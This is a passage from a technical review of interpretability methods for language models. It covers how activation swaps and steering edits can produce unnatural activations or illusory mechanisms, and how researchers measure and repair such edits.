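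and the highest score wins, with ties going to the earlier letter. After the case 1 edit, u₃ is 0.5, so the scores are 0.25, 0.25 and v − 0.5. The answer is A, though only on a tie, as long as v is at most 0.75. Once v passes 0.75, the answer jumps to C.

On natural activations u₃ is 0, so C's score is v − 1 and cannot be the highest until v exceeds 1.25. If a researcher tests the edit only in contexts where v is below 0.75, it appears to work as intended. At v = 1 the same edit produces class C, which no natural activation would produce in that context. The case 2 edit leaves u₃ at 0 and does not have this side effect.

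Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, meaning one that affects behaviour in some contexts but not in others. Ruling it out would require testing the edit in every context, which they consider infeasible.

### Changes that later layers ignore

An edit can also move an activation far from any natural activation without doing harm. In the first network, adding (2, 0, 5, −3) to any activation leaves all three hidden units unchanged. Unit u₁ changes by 0.75 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0, u₂ depends only on h₂, which stays the same, and u₃ changes by 2 − 5 + 3 = 0. This vector is about seven times as long as the difference vector that activated the hidden pathway, so how far an edit moves an activation from natural ones is a poor guide to how much harm it does.

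A layer's null space is the set of changes to its input that its weights cancel. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to all the remaining layers together, calling a change behaviourally null if it leaves the final output the same for every activation under study. They regard such changes as harmless to claims about the computation as a whole.

Changes that cancel out may still matter for claims about the steps inside the network. After adding (2, 0, 5, −3), the input to u₁ has the same total, but h₁ contributes 1.5 more than before and h₄ contributes 1.5 less. A researcher who wanted to measure how much each number contributes to u₁ would get the wrong answer. Likewise, a change might alter what layer 12 computes but cancel out before the output. This would undermine a claim about layer 12, though not one about the output.

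### How a swap can combine two useless directions

Grant and colleagues' hidden unit became active because the edit pushed a number outside its natural range. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap along a single direction can do something similar, even though it copies a coordinate that a real input produced. Their smallest example is a network that outputs its input x. It computes

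h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The first number, h₁, is causally disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second, h₂, is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 on every input. Only h₃ carries x to the output. The table shows what happens when the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| Swapped direction | Edited activation | Output |
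|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| equal mix of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Neither h₁ nor h₂ works alone, but a direction that mixes them works as well as h₃. The unit vector for the mix is (0.71, 0.71, 0). The coordinate along it is 0.71 in the base and 3.54 in the source, and the difference comes entirely from h₁. The swap adds this difference times the unit vector, which is (2, 2, 0). The 2 added to h₁ has no effect, while the 2 added to h₂ raises the output by 4. The swap therefore carries information about the source from h₁ to the output through h₂. No input produces the edited activation, because h₂ is 0 for every input.

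The swap gives the right output for every pair of inputs, so a larger test set would not reveal the problem. Distributed alignment search, which looks for directions whose swaps give the right output, could select this direction as easily as h₃. Makelov and colleagues also prove that, when a disconnected direction is combined with a dormant one, an equal mix has the largest effect.

They expect such pairs to exist in many layers of a language model. A multilayer perceptron first expands its input into a longer list of hidden numbers, then multiplies that list by an output matrix. In GPT-2 Small the list has 3,072 numbers and the output only 768, so the list can vary in at least 2,304 dimensions without changing the output. If an earlier layer has written a concept into the running sum for a later layer to use, the hidden numbers of any perceptron in between will vary with the concept, and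 much of that variation can fall in those dimensions. The output matrix can also write in nearly any direction, including the one that the later layer uses. A misleading direction can then be built from these two parts, even if the perceptron contributes nothing to the task.

### Evidence from GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with the name task that Sutter and colleagues also used. In this task, a sentence introduces two people and repeats one of their names, and the model has to supply the other. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this information to copy the other name instead of the repeated one. The perceptron in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found it contributed little.

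Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for name position in that perceptron's hidden numbers and another in the running sum after layer 8. They swapped the value along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, which should make the model choose the repeated name. They measured the percentage by which the swap reduced the model's log-odds of the correct name over the repeated one. At 100% the two names are equally likely on average, and above 100% the model prefers the repeated name.

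| What they swapped | Reduction in log-odds | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, all hidden numbers | −8% | 0.0% |
| Perceptron, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Perceptron, learned direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Running sum, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Running sum, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Running sum, learned direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

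In the perceptron, swapping everything slightly strengthened the correct answer, while swapping one direction removed almost half the log-odds. Most of that effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores. The direction in the running sum kept most of its effect in the same test. (Every part of the running sum affects something later, so here the "ignored part" was whatever three of the name-copying heads do not use.)

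Makelov and colleagues also replaced the perceptron's weights with random ones and trained a new direction on the resulting hidden activations. Swapping values along this direction reduced the log-odds more than swapping them along the original direction had. A random perceptron has learned nothing about names, so the swap's success must depend on the perceptron's position in the network.

They found the same pattern with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Swapping the value along a learned direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished if they removed the ignored part of the direction or swapped all of the perceptron's hidden numbers. They recommend making swaps in the running sum, since everything written at a position passes through it, and checking a direction by more than its effect on the output.

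### Whether the effect is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues called these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that the geometry is common but consider it a fact about how networks represent information. Natural activations vary in some directions and later weights ignore some directions. Training does not prevent the two sets from overlapping, so even a good direction can have a component that later weights ignore.

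To show this, they apply the test to h₃ in the three-number network, where everyone agrees that h₃ carries the input. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a part along those weights, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the test removes. In their calculation, swapping with the first part alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the good direction loses 80% of its effect and fails the test. The misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect in the same calculation, so the test would rank it above the good one.

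This result depends on a choice of scale. A swap normally uses a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it restores the full effect, giving an output of 5. It does the same for the misleading direction, whose remaining part points the same way. The test therefore can't identify the good direction here under either scaling, because a network with one output number has only one direction that affects its output. GPT-2's perceptron has 768 outputs, so the two kinds of direction can give different results, as they did in the experiment.

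Wu and colleagues also question the experimental evidence. The perceptron direction changed only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets about 92% right, which they would treat as a failure to find anything. When they repeated the search, the directions they found changed 4% of answers in the perceptron and 70% in the running sum, so the search would have led them to the correct location. They add that log-odds can halve without changing the answer, for example when a probability goes from 50.5% to 50.25%.

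That example understates the measured effect. GPT-2 typically favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in log-odds lowers this to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to the same task, so a large shift from one of them matters even if the answer stays the same. Still, a researcher using the stricter score would not have been misled in this experiment.

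The objection to the facts experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may fit only that pair, and that the algorithm it supports is "return the source's answer". The name experiment avoids this weakness because its test sentences used new names and a new template.

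Their last argument is that one network can match several algorithms. In the three-number network, the equal mix of h₁ and h₂ contributes x to the output. The direction perpendicular to it, (−0.71, 0.71, 0), contributes −x, and h₃ contributes x. The total is x − x + x = x, so we can describe the input as reaching the output through either h₃ or the mix. Makelov and colleagues agree that rotating the axes makes their misleading direction look like the real one. But they reply that contributions in real perceptrons would have to cancel almost exactly, in layer after layer and even with random weights, which they find implausible. They also admit that nobody has a definition of the true explanation that would settle the question.

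### Effects larger than the network's own

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why a learned direction can do more than the whole activation that contains it. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w list how strongly the output responds to each number in the activation. For small changes, swapping along a unit direction d changes the output by about

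(d·Δ)(d·w).

The first factor is how much the source differs from the base along d, and the second is how strongly the output responds to movement along d. Adding up these effects over a full set of perpendicular directions gives w·Δ, the effect of swapping the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole swap only if the combined effect of the others moves the output the opposite way.

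In Makelov and colleagues' small network, Δ is (4, 0, 4) and w is (0, 2, 1). The equal mix has an effect of 4, the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −4, and h₃ has an effect of 4, for a total of 4. The direction halfway between Δ and w has the largest effect. It raises the output by 8.3, to 9.3, while the source input itself gives only 5.

Distributed alignment search usually trains a direction to make the source's answer as probable as possible, which rewards a larger effect even after the swap has matched the source. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect of swaps in fourteen models at a point just before the output, where swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. Swapping along the typical learned direction had 1.6 to 3 times that effect, depending on the model. When they instead trained directions from the same starting points to match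 the effect of changing the input, the swap's effect was typically within 3% of that target.

They then examined 18,221 places inside six smaller models. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of them, or about 90%. At 4,300 places, it changed the output even though swapping the whole activation had no significant effect, alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of changing the input. But when one model processed a film review, swapping the whole activation at a verb had 9% of the effect of changing the input, while the learned direction had 86%.

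All these places were in the running sum, so Makelov and colleagues' advice to work there does not prevent the problem. In a mild case from their own table, the learned direction in the running sum scored 140.7% and the whole activation 123.6%. How researchers choose the direction also matters. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its swaps partly by arguing that its method looks for nearly independent subspaces and does not try to maximise the effect of a swap.

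The formula assumes that the output changes in proportion to the edit, so it doesn't describe a unit like u₃ in the first example, which stays at 0 until the edit pushes it past a threshold. Researchers need a different experiment to find out how often edits activate such units.

### Planting hidden pathways

In a real network, researchers don't know which successful edits used a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway responded to one direction in a later layer, with a threshold just above the highest value that any test prompt produced. The test prompts left the pathways inactive, so the models' answers didn't change. The researchers could then switch the pathways off after an edit to see whether the edit still worked.

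When the task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", distributed alignment search strongly tended to use the planted pathways. Pathways of the three types that pushed individual units outside their natural range supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the successful swaps. In GPT-2 the learned swaps succeeded about 90% of the time, so a high success rate is not the safeguard that Wu and colleagues' argument suggests, at least when such pathways exist. When the task was to choose singular or plural verbs, that share of successful swaps was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in the largest model. Liu and Chen suggest that GPT-2 relied less on the pathways in this task because its natural signal for grammatical number is strong.

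Distance from natural activations did not identify the misleading swaps. When a successful edit on the he-or-she task that needed a planted pathway was paired with one that didn't, the edit that needed the pathway was farther from its nearest natural activation in only 21% to 46% of pairs. Liu and Chen think this is because a pathway that favours the expected answer lets a small edit change the decision, whereas an edit that works through the normal mechanism often must be larger.

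Planting pathways shows what can happen, but not how often networks have such pathways on their own. To estimate this, Liu and Chen repeated the edits in unmodified models while holding every later perceptron unit they examined within its natural range. An edit that needs units outside that range should then lose much of its effect. Among successful whole-activation swaps, average-difference edits and ordinary learned swaps, at most 0.8% lost more than the model's typical margin between the two answers.

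Liu and Chen also searched for directions after excluding the ones most likely to carry the real signal. In Pythia-6.9B, this search still found swaps that worked, and none of the 2,232 successes with the fewest directions excluded failed the check. That supports Wu and colleagues' view that real information can spread over many directions. But in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task failed it. They call these 49 candidates, because they can't confirm the cause without a planted pathway.

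The low rate for ordinary edits is reassuring only for the kind of pathway the check can detect. The check detected 80% to 94% of misleading swaps when planted pathways pushed single units out of range, but at most 2.6% when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was new. It also covered only perceptron units at the last position in the text. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that about half of the excess effect of learned directions inside their models depended on changes in attention, which this check would miss.

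### Why harm depends on the claim

The case 1 edit to the four-number network is good evidence that adding the difference vector produces class A when v is at most 0.75, but not that natural class-A activations get their answer through u₃. It would also be wrong to predict that the edit will keep producing class A in other contexts. Grant and colleagues conclude that nobody can make a permanent list of harmless departures from natural activations, because which departures are harmless depends on the claim. A researcher may even write to a direction that later layers seem to ignore, to test whether they do ignore it.

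This matters for methods that edit facts. ROME, a method by Kevin Meng and colleagues, changes a fact by making a small update to one perceptron's output matrix. Makelov and colleagues found that, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they could closely imitate this update by editing activations along one direction. When they removed the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores, the imitation scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer.

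An edit that works through a dormant pathway is fine for someone who only wants the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But its success doesn't show that the edited layer stored the original fact. Peter Hase and colleagues had found that the editing method ROME works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored, and a dormant pathway would explain how.

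## Checking and repairing an edited activation

Nobody can rule out every hidden pathway in advance, but a researcher can measure how unusual an edited activation is, try to make it less unusual, and see whether the conclusion changes. The steps, in order, are:

1. Compare the edited activations with natural ones that have the intended concept value.
2. Look for an input that produces an activation close to the edited one.
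3. If no such input turns up, and the claim is about how the network normally works, repair the edit.
4. Measure the repaired activation again, and test it in contexts that played no part in the earlier steps.

### Comparing edited activations with natural ones

Grant and colleagues pair each edited activation with the natural activation that the edit should imitate. If an edit changes Monday to Thursday, for example, its counterpart could come from the same sentence with "Thursday" in it. They then calculate the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that turns one set of points into the other:

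EMD = min (1/N) Σ ‖hᵢ − ĥ_π(i)‖

Here the hᵢ are N natural activations, the ĥ are N edited ones, and π pairs each natural activation with a different edited one. The minimum is over all such pairings. Two sets of natural activations also differ from each other, so Grant and colleagues use the distance between the natural sample and the natural counterparts as a baseline.

They applied this to three common methods. The first was mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two average activations. They tested it in Llama 3 8B on 100 texts, at four token positions each. The second was sparse autoencoder reconstruction, without clamping, of 2,000 activations from the same model. The third was Boundless DAS, a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many directions to swap, with 1,000 swaps. All three produced activations farther from the natural sample than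 the baseline, even though such edits often give the intended answers. Grant and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the methods invalid or their conclusions wrong.

### What each measure can miss

In thousands of dimensions, the average activation can be closer to natural activations than they are to each other. Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates that vary independently, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two natural activations are then about √(2 × 4,096) = 90.5 apart, and this distance rarely varies by more than 3. The average activation, which is all zeros, is only about 64 from each of them. Judged by its distance to natural activations, the average therefore looks more natural than any of them, although none is near it. A bell-shaped density fitted to the same data has the same problem, because it peaks at the average.

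A small but important change can also have little effect on a distance computed over so many coordinates. If we add a coordinate that is 0 on every input and set it to 5, a distance of 90.5 grows by only 0.14, even though the edit could activate a hidden pathway.

| Check | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | an edit far from everything recorded | a small move along an unused direction |
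| Earth mover's distance | a shift of the whole set of edits | a few extreme edits among many ordinary ones |
| Plot of two principal components | a large shift in the two directions plotted | changes in all the other directions |
| Convex hull (all weighted averages of natural activations) | a value beyond the recorded range | a gap inside the range, such as the centre of the weekday circle |
| Distance to a flat surface through nearby activations | a move away from the surface | a move along the surface, past the last natural activation |
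| Estimated density | a point where natural activations are rare | an empty region that the estimate smooths over |

The convex hull check would also flag almost any new activation from ordinary text as unnatural. The 2,000 activations in the autoencoder test span at most 1,999 of the model's 4,096 dimensions, so their hull has no width in the others, and almost any new natural activation would fall outside it.

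Grant and colleagues also measure how well an activation's nearest neighbours can reproduce it as a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1. The weights can be negative, so this check may not detect extrapolation. For example, neighbours at 0 and 1 reproduce the value 10 exactly, with weights of −9 and 10.

Plots can be the most misleading check because they look convincing. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that sparse autoencoder reconstructions of Llama 8B activations were hard to tell from real ones in a plot of the first two principal components. But the Fréchet distance between reconstructions and real activations was 6.91, compared with 2.60 between two samples of real activations. Putting the reconstructions into the model also raised its prediction loss by 0.20. Grant and colleagues did see shifts in their plots, which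 they fitted to natural and edited activations together, but the earth mover's distance didn't always agree with how different the two sets looked.

The Fréchet distance compares only the averages and covariances of two sets of points. The seven points of the weekday circle can have the same average and covariance as a bell-shaped cloud, which gives a distance of 0 even though the cloud is densest at the circle's centre, where there are no weekday points.

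*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) ran simpler checks on edits to the model Gemma 3. The edited activations had cosine similarities above 0.99 with the originals, and their lengths were 0.91 to 1.10 times the original lengths. For the middle 90% of natural pairs, cosine similarities ranged from 0.997 to 1.000 and length ratios from 0.90 to 1.11. The edited lengths fit the natural range, but the cosine similarities may not, since a value of 0.992 would be above 0.99 and still too low. A further control is more persuasive because edits at other token positions moved the activations about as far but didn't have the same effect, which makes general disruption an unlikely explanation.

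Cosines this close to 1 also suggest that the activations share a large common part, which can hide an edit. Suppose each weekday's activation is a shared vector of length 20 plus a point on a circle of radius 1, perpendicular to that vector. If we move Monday to the circle's empty centre, its cosine with the original is 0.9988. Wednesday's cosine with the original Monday is 0.9970, so the edited activation appears more similar to Monday than Wednesday does. Subtracting the shared vector first would expose the edit, because the edit reduces the length of what remains from 1 to 0.

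No single number is enough to check an edited activation. It helps to measure the concept's few directions separately from the rest of the activation, and to look at the worst edits as well as the average. The perturbation sensitivity discussed earlier can add another clue.

### Looking for an input that produces the edit

An edit that is far from every recorded activation might still be close to one that an untested input produces. The simplest way to look for such an input is to ask the model for the intended value in words. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared steered activations with those produced by a prompt asking for the same character trait. It measured the mismatch as a relative error, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no better than not steering.

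Two prompts that ask for the same trait in different words produce different activations, and the difference between them is a sensible allowance for error. From layer 10 onwards, a steering method trained to imitate a prompt came closer to that prompt's activations than a reworded prompt did. This comparison only works for values that someone can write a prompt for.

Avitan and colleagues let a model write the text instead. Their method turns an edited activation into a string counterfactual, a text that should have that activation. They tested it on short biographies:

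1. Encode a biography as a single vector, the average of its word vectors in the last layer of an encoder called GTR-base.
2. Edit the vector to change the person's gender.
3. Have a second model, trained to reverse the encoder, write a text from the edited vector.
4. Encode that text, compare the result with the edited vector, and revise the text to reduce the difference. Repeat this up to 20 times.

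One edit, called MiMiC, changes the vectors for one gender so that their average and covariance match those for the other. Human readers judged the person to be male in 82% of the texts made from women's biographies, compared with 3% of the originals. For men's biographies, they judged the person to be female in 86% of the texts, compared with 10% of the originals.

The texts also show what else an edit changes. Edits from female to male made words such as "developer" more common, and edits from male to female often replaced "Dr." with "Ms". In one lawyer's biography, a stronger edit towards female added child custody to the areas of practice.

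The inverter introduces some changes of its own, so Avitan and colleagues also reconstructed biographies from unedited vectors. These reconstructions were more predictable than the originals, with a perplexity of 18.2 against 22.6 under the language model Mistral 7B, so the inverter seems to simplify the text. It also sometimes changed numbers and places. A classifier trained to identify professions from reconstructed biographies was 81.5% accurate, compared with 86.4% for one trained on the originals.

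An inverter can produce text for almost any vector, so fluent text doesn't prove that the edited activation was natural. Given the point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday on the weekday circle, an inverter might output "Tuesday", and the mismatch would appear only when that text was encoded again and its activation compared with the edited one. The edit passes this test if the two are about as close as an unedited activation and its reconstruction. The text is then an actual input that produces nearly the same state. If the edit fails, there may be no such input, or the inverter may have failed to find it.

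Erasing gender, for example, leaves a value with no obvious matching text. Another edit, LEACE, removes the information that a linear classifier could use to identify gender. After the researchers applied it to women's biographies, the inverter usually filled in a familiar gender. Readers judged 66% of its texts to be about men, 26% about women and 8% unclear.

### Training an edit to stay close to natural examples

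If the distances are large and no input turns up, the researcher can change how the edit works. Grant and colleagues add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, to the training that finds a concept's directions. For each swap, they collect natural activations that already have the values the edited activation should have, and average them to get a target h_CL. The penalty on the edited activation ĥ is

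½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL),

which falls as ĥ gets closer to the target and points more nearly in the same direction.

In the Boundless DAS experiment, a small weight on this penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering swap accuracy. Grant and colleagues then tried a version of the penalty that applies only to the concept's directions. They made artificial activations from a two-by-five grid of values, which gave ten classes. They added noise and 16 irrelevant coordinates, then trained a small network to recognise the classes.

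| Training for the swap directions | Earth mover's distance along the two axes | Swap accuracy on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward correct answers | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Penalise distance from natural examples | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

Both methods gave nearly perfect answers, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that one produced much less natural activations than the other.

The difference mattered more when Grant and colleagues tested transfer. They split eight of the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced group, learned directions on one, and tested them on the other. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on the other group was lower when the distance during training was larger (linear fit, R² = 0.73).

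The slope was a modest −0.34, so a difference of 0.025, as in the table, would predict a drop of about 0.9 percentage points. Some runs transferred much worse than the line predicts. A large distance is a useful warning sign here, but a small one doesn't guarantee good transfer, and Grant and colleagues say that reducing the distance isn't guaranteed to remove hidden pathways.

The penalty needs natural activations with the intended values. In the Boundless DAS task, the values were continuous and the dataset had few suitable matches, so the researchers generated new inputs with the right values. That isn't possible for a value that no input produces. The method can make a swap to Thursday more like a natural Thursday, but it has no target for cheerfulness at ten times its natural maximum. Averaging other examples to create a target wouldn't solve this, since the average can also fall in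 a region with no natural activations, like the earlier midpoint that the network assigned to the wrong class.

### Repairing edits with a generative model

Another way to repair an edit is to learn what natural activations look like and move the edited one towards them. Wurgaft and colleagues' manifold steering does this with a curve through averages of labelled activations. A generative model can do it without labels or assumptions about the curve's shape. Luo and colleagues trained such models on one billion activations from ordinary web text.

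Their method, called a generative latent prior, is a diffusion model. During training, it mixes a natural activation z with random noise ε,

z_t = (1 − t)z + tε,

where t runs from 0 for no noise to 1 for pure noise. A network learns to predict ε − z, the direction from the activation to the noise. Following that direction backwards from pure noise produces a new activation. To repair an edit, the researcher mixes the edited activation with noise at t = 0.5 and removes the noise in 20 small steps. More noise allows a bigger correction but preserves less of the edit.

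The quality of the repair depends on how well the generative model has learned the distribution of real activations. For Llama 1B, the best version generated activations at a Fréchet distance of 0.53 from real ones, not far from the 0.22 between two real samples. For Llama 8B, the distance was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between real samples and 6.91 for sparse autoencoder reconstructions. The 8B result is closer to the distance for reconstructions than to the distance between real samples, although generating activations from pure noise is harder than reconstructing them.

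The repairs still helped. Luo and colleagues steered models towards positive sentiment, sparse autoencoder features, and personas such as an evil one. Another language model scored the text for fluency and for how strongly it expressed the concept. At the same fluency, repaired edits generally expressed the concept more strongly. With sentiment, the repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the activation itself. Given the opening "as a young child," one steered model repeated "I was a very good student" until the text ended. With the repair, it began a sensible story about a little girl.

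### Whether the repair keeps the intended value

A complete repair turns the edited activation into one that some input could produce, so it cannot preserve a concept value that no input produces. To keep such a value, a repair must either stop partway or correct only the other parts of the activation.

We can work out what an ideal denoiser would do in a simple case. Suppose natural activations follow a bell curve along some direction, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, measured in units of the noise. If we write the value c and repair at t = 0.5, the value that remains is on average

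cσ/√(σ² + 1).

| Natural spread σ along the direction | Share of the written value that remains |
|---|---|
| 3 | 95% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0 (unused direction) | 0% |

The repair keeps most of an edit along a direction in which natural activations vary widely, and erases an edit along a direction in which they don't vary. It may fail to bring an extreme value back into range. With σ = 1, a value of 10 becomes about 7, which is still about seven standard deviations from the average.

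The result is different if only separate values occur. Suppose inputs produce only −1 (Monday) and 1 (Tuesday), equally often. An ideal repair at t = 0.5 then turns 0.2 into Tuesday about 58% of the time and into Monday about 42% of the time. Because the repair never returns 0.2, a researcher who tested its output would be testing Monday and Tuesday, not the value between them.

One of Luo and colleagues' examples suggests that a repair can preserve a concept while losing other information. They steered a model along a feature for proper nouns and significant dates and asked it to solve a cubic equation. With repaired activations, the model wrote an invented history of "the supercomputer equation", full of dates, instead of solving it. Their repair model processes each token's activation separately, with no access to the surrounding text. Prediction loss rose by 0.05 even when they used it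 on unedited activations. They suggest also giving the repair model the original activation to reduce this loss.

Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) investigated the question more directly in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, using ESM-2, a model that predicts the amino acids in a protein sequence. The intended value is easier to check in protein sequences because a formula can calculate a property such as hydrophobicity, the tendency to repel water, from the finished sequence.

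The researchers first measured the generative model's loss when predicting noise, which should be higher for unusual activations. The loss was 0.869 for real activations, 1.743 after the strongest steering and 0.944 after repair. The repair removed over 90% of the increase, but the researchers used the same generative model to make the repair and to measure the loss. A measure that didn't depend on this model would give better evidence of whether the repaired activations were natural.

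To generate a protein, they hid 10% of its amino acids at a time, edited the activations at those positions, and let the model choose replacements, repeating this for 30 rounds. They steered hydrophobicity up in some proteins and down in others, then measured the difference in hydrophobicity between the two groups. With the strongest steering, the difference was 1.40 without repair and 3.38 with it. At one-fifth of that strength, it was 0.11 without repair, which could have been chance, and 0.97 with it. The repair kept the direction of the edit and more than doubled its effect, possibly because the unnatural part of the edit had interfered with the layers that use the edited activations.

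However, the repair also changed the property when there was no steering at all:

| Starting proteins | Change in hydrophobicity without repair | Change with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Low hydrophobicity | +0.35 | +1.15 |
| High hydrophobicity | −0.28 | +0.54 |

Without repair, replacing amino acids moved both groups towards the middle. With repair, both became more hydrophobic, mainly because the proteins gained leucine and valine. Hinjos and Urcelay conclude that moving activations towards common ones itself pushes proteins towards the composition typical of the generative model.

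The same thing happened when a sparse autoencoder feature for helices, a common shape in proteins, was clamped. Repair alone raised the share of amino acids in helices from 54% to 77%. Adding a clamp, at up to five times the highest value seen on real proteins, never raised it above 80%. Almost all of the increase came from the repair, but without the unclamped comparison it could easily have been credited to the clamp.

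When Hinjos and Urcelay ran the finished protein sequences through ESM-2 again, the activations from the repaired version were no closer to natural ones than those from the unrepaired version. The model recalculates every activation from the amino acids it has chosen, so it doesn't keep the repaired vectors. Rewriting so much of the protein, even without steering or repair, also lowered a standard estimate of confidence in its predicted fold by 27% to 55%, depending on the starting group.

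### Testing the repaired edit

If repairing an edited activation changes the result, the original edit may have relied on something unnatural, or the repair may have replaced the value the edit set. To distinguish these, the researcher can measure the concept's value before and after the repair with a probe that was not used in the edit or the repair. The researcher can also repair some unedited activations to see what the repair does by itself.

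Grant and colleagues propose a further test of whether the unnatural part of an edit matters. They fit a flat surface to the nearest natural activations of the intended class and project the edited activation onto it. The unnatural part, v, is the difference between the edited activation and its projection. They add v to many natural activations and classify it as harmless if the output never changes by more than a chosen tolerance.

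In the four-number network from the previous section, the choice of output affects which edits pass the test. The case 1 edit, which worked through the hidden unit u₃, gives v = (0, 0, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the four natural activations changes two of the scores but none of the answers. The case 2 edit, which left u₃ at 0, gives v = (0, 0, 0, 0.5). Adding this to the second class-B activation changes its answer to A. The edit that used the hidden pathway would therefore pass a test based on answers, while the one that didn't would fail. Both would fail a strict test based on scores.

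The surface is also only an estimate. Oozeer and colleagues, whose steering method learns such a surface, treat it as a useful approximation to a finite, clustered set of activations rather than a smooth surface that exists in the model.

Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any departure that affects later layers and checking whether the edit's effect depends on context. Researchers can check for context dependence by repeating the edit with new wording, topics and tasks, including some in which it should have no effect. They should choose these before seeing the results. Variety matters more than the number of tests, because a side effect like the one in the earlier three-class example appears only in some contexts.

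### Training a network with planned gaps

Repairs would matter less if training left no unexpected gaps where researchers want to edit. Peng Xu, Jackie Cheung and Yanshuai Cao described such gaps in 2020 in text autoencoders, which compress a sentence into a vector and then reconstruct the sentence from it. Changing the vector often moved it into what they called a vacant region, where the decoder failed to produce sensible text. They trained the autoencoder to keep its vectors inside a simplex and made edits only there.

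*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a summary of a 2026 workshop paper, describes a method that reserves a place for a few chosen concepts instead of arranging the whole space. The researchers trained a small autoencoder to compress colours into four or five numbers and reconstruct them. Every activation had length 1, so they all lay on a sphere. One part of the training pushed activations apart, and another pulled examples labelled "red" towards a fixed direction. This took only about 83 labelled examples out of 96,064, and some of those labels were deliberately wrong.

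Removing the red component from the activations had almost exactly the effect expected from the geometry. The reconstruction error for red rose from 0 to 0.28, while the error for colours perpendicular to red, such as lime and purple, did not change. For other colours, the error grew with the square of their cosine similarity to red (R² = 0.99).

Permanently deleting the red direction by setting its weights to zero was harder. It also damaged cyan, because the network had used its negative half for other colours, and the R² fell to 0.37. The researchers trained a second version that first pushed every colour away from the red direction and later allowed red to return at one end. Deleting the direction in this version affected red and similar colours but left cyan intact, with an R² of 0.98.

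The second version leaves a larger gap than the first, since no input colour produces a value in the negative half of the red direction, but a researcher using it knows where the gap is. The researchers have tried the method only on this small autoencoder. They note that in a transformer, a concept might bypass the reserved direction, for example through attention to earlier words that mention it.

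The two ways of removing red also leave the activation in different places. Subtracting the red component moves it off the sphere, to a point that no colour produces, and the decoder outputs roughly middle grey. Deleting the weights takes effect before the network rescales the activation to length 1, so the activation ends up back on the sphere, at the place of some other colour that nobody chose. The expected error is 1/4 for middle grey and 1/3 for a random colour, close to the measured 0.28 for subtraction and 0.34 for deletion. In this network, subtraction came closer to representing "no particular colour", even though it produced an unnatural activation.
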